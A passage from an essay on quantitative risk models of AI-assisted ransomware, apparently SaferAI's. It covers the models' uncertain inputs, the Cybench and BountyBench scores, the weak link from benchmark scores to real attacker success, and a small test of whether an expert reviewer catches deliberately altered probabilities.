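| Damage per attack | Company surveys, records of ransom payments | Rare, very large losses |
| Number of groups | Counts of known gangs and their members | How many fit the scenario |
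| Attempts and chance of success | Some records of successful attacks | The number of failures |
| Effect of AI | Benchmark scores | How a score changes real attacks |

Even the best-documented input, the share of victims who pay a ransom, is uncertain. It is about 30 percent in two of the sources that Murray and colleagues consulted, and 56 percent or more in a survey by a security company. But the inputs can be checked against total payments. Extending Murray and colleagues' estimates to all ransomware criminals gives about $600 million a year, compared with $813 million recorded worldwide in 2024. An input distribution that often produced a hundred times as much ransom would be inconsistent with recent payments.

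It might still be right about the future. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that attackers keep adapting to new defences, so models based on past data soon go out of date. The SaferAI models assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI and that defences don't improve. Either assumption could substantially change the estimated harm, and neither has a distribution.

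The models also use AI systems' scores on two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). In October 2025, the best scores were about 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. These scores are fairly precise and anyone can check them, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a score to a change in attackers' success. For instance, they use Cybench scores to predict the size of ransom payments, while admitting that the two are probably only weakly related.

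Controlled experiments could supply part of this link by comparing people's success with and without AI, but they are expensive and cover only existing systems. Nobody could realistically run one on a state's best spies. An earlier paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), concluded that with so few precedents, the first models would have to depend heavily on experts.

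Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review catches bad inputs. They secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasoning to match, and asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. The expert objected to all three altered values. They had raised one of these, the chance of running malicious code, from 50 to 85 percent, and he suggested 60. This is mildly reassuring, but he was the only reviewer, and they had warned him that some values might be false. He also had years of experience with the kind of attack he was reviewing, which did not involve AI. No reviewer has comparable experience of attackers with much more capable AI, or of the last steps in Carlsmith's chain.
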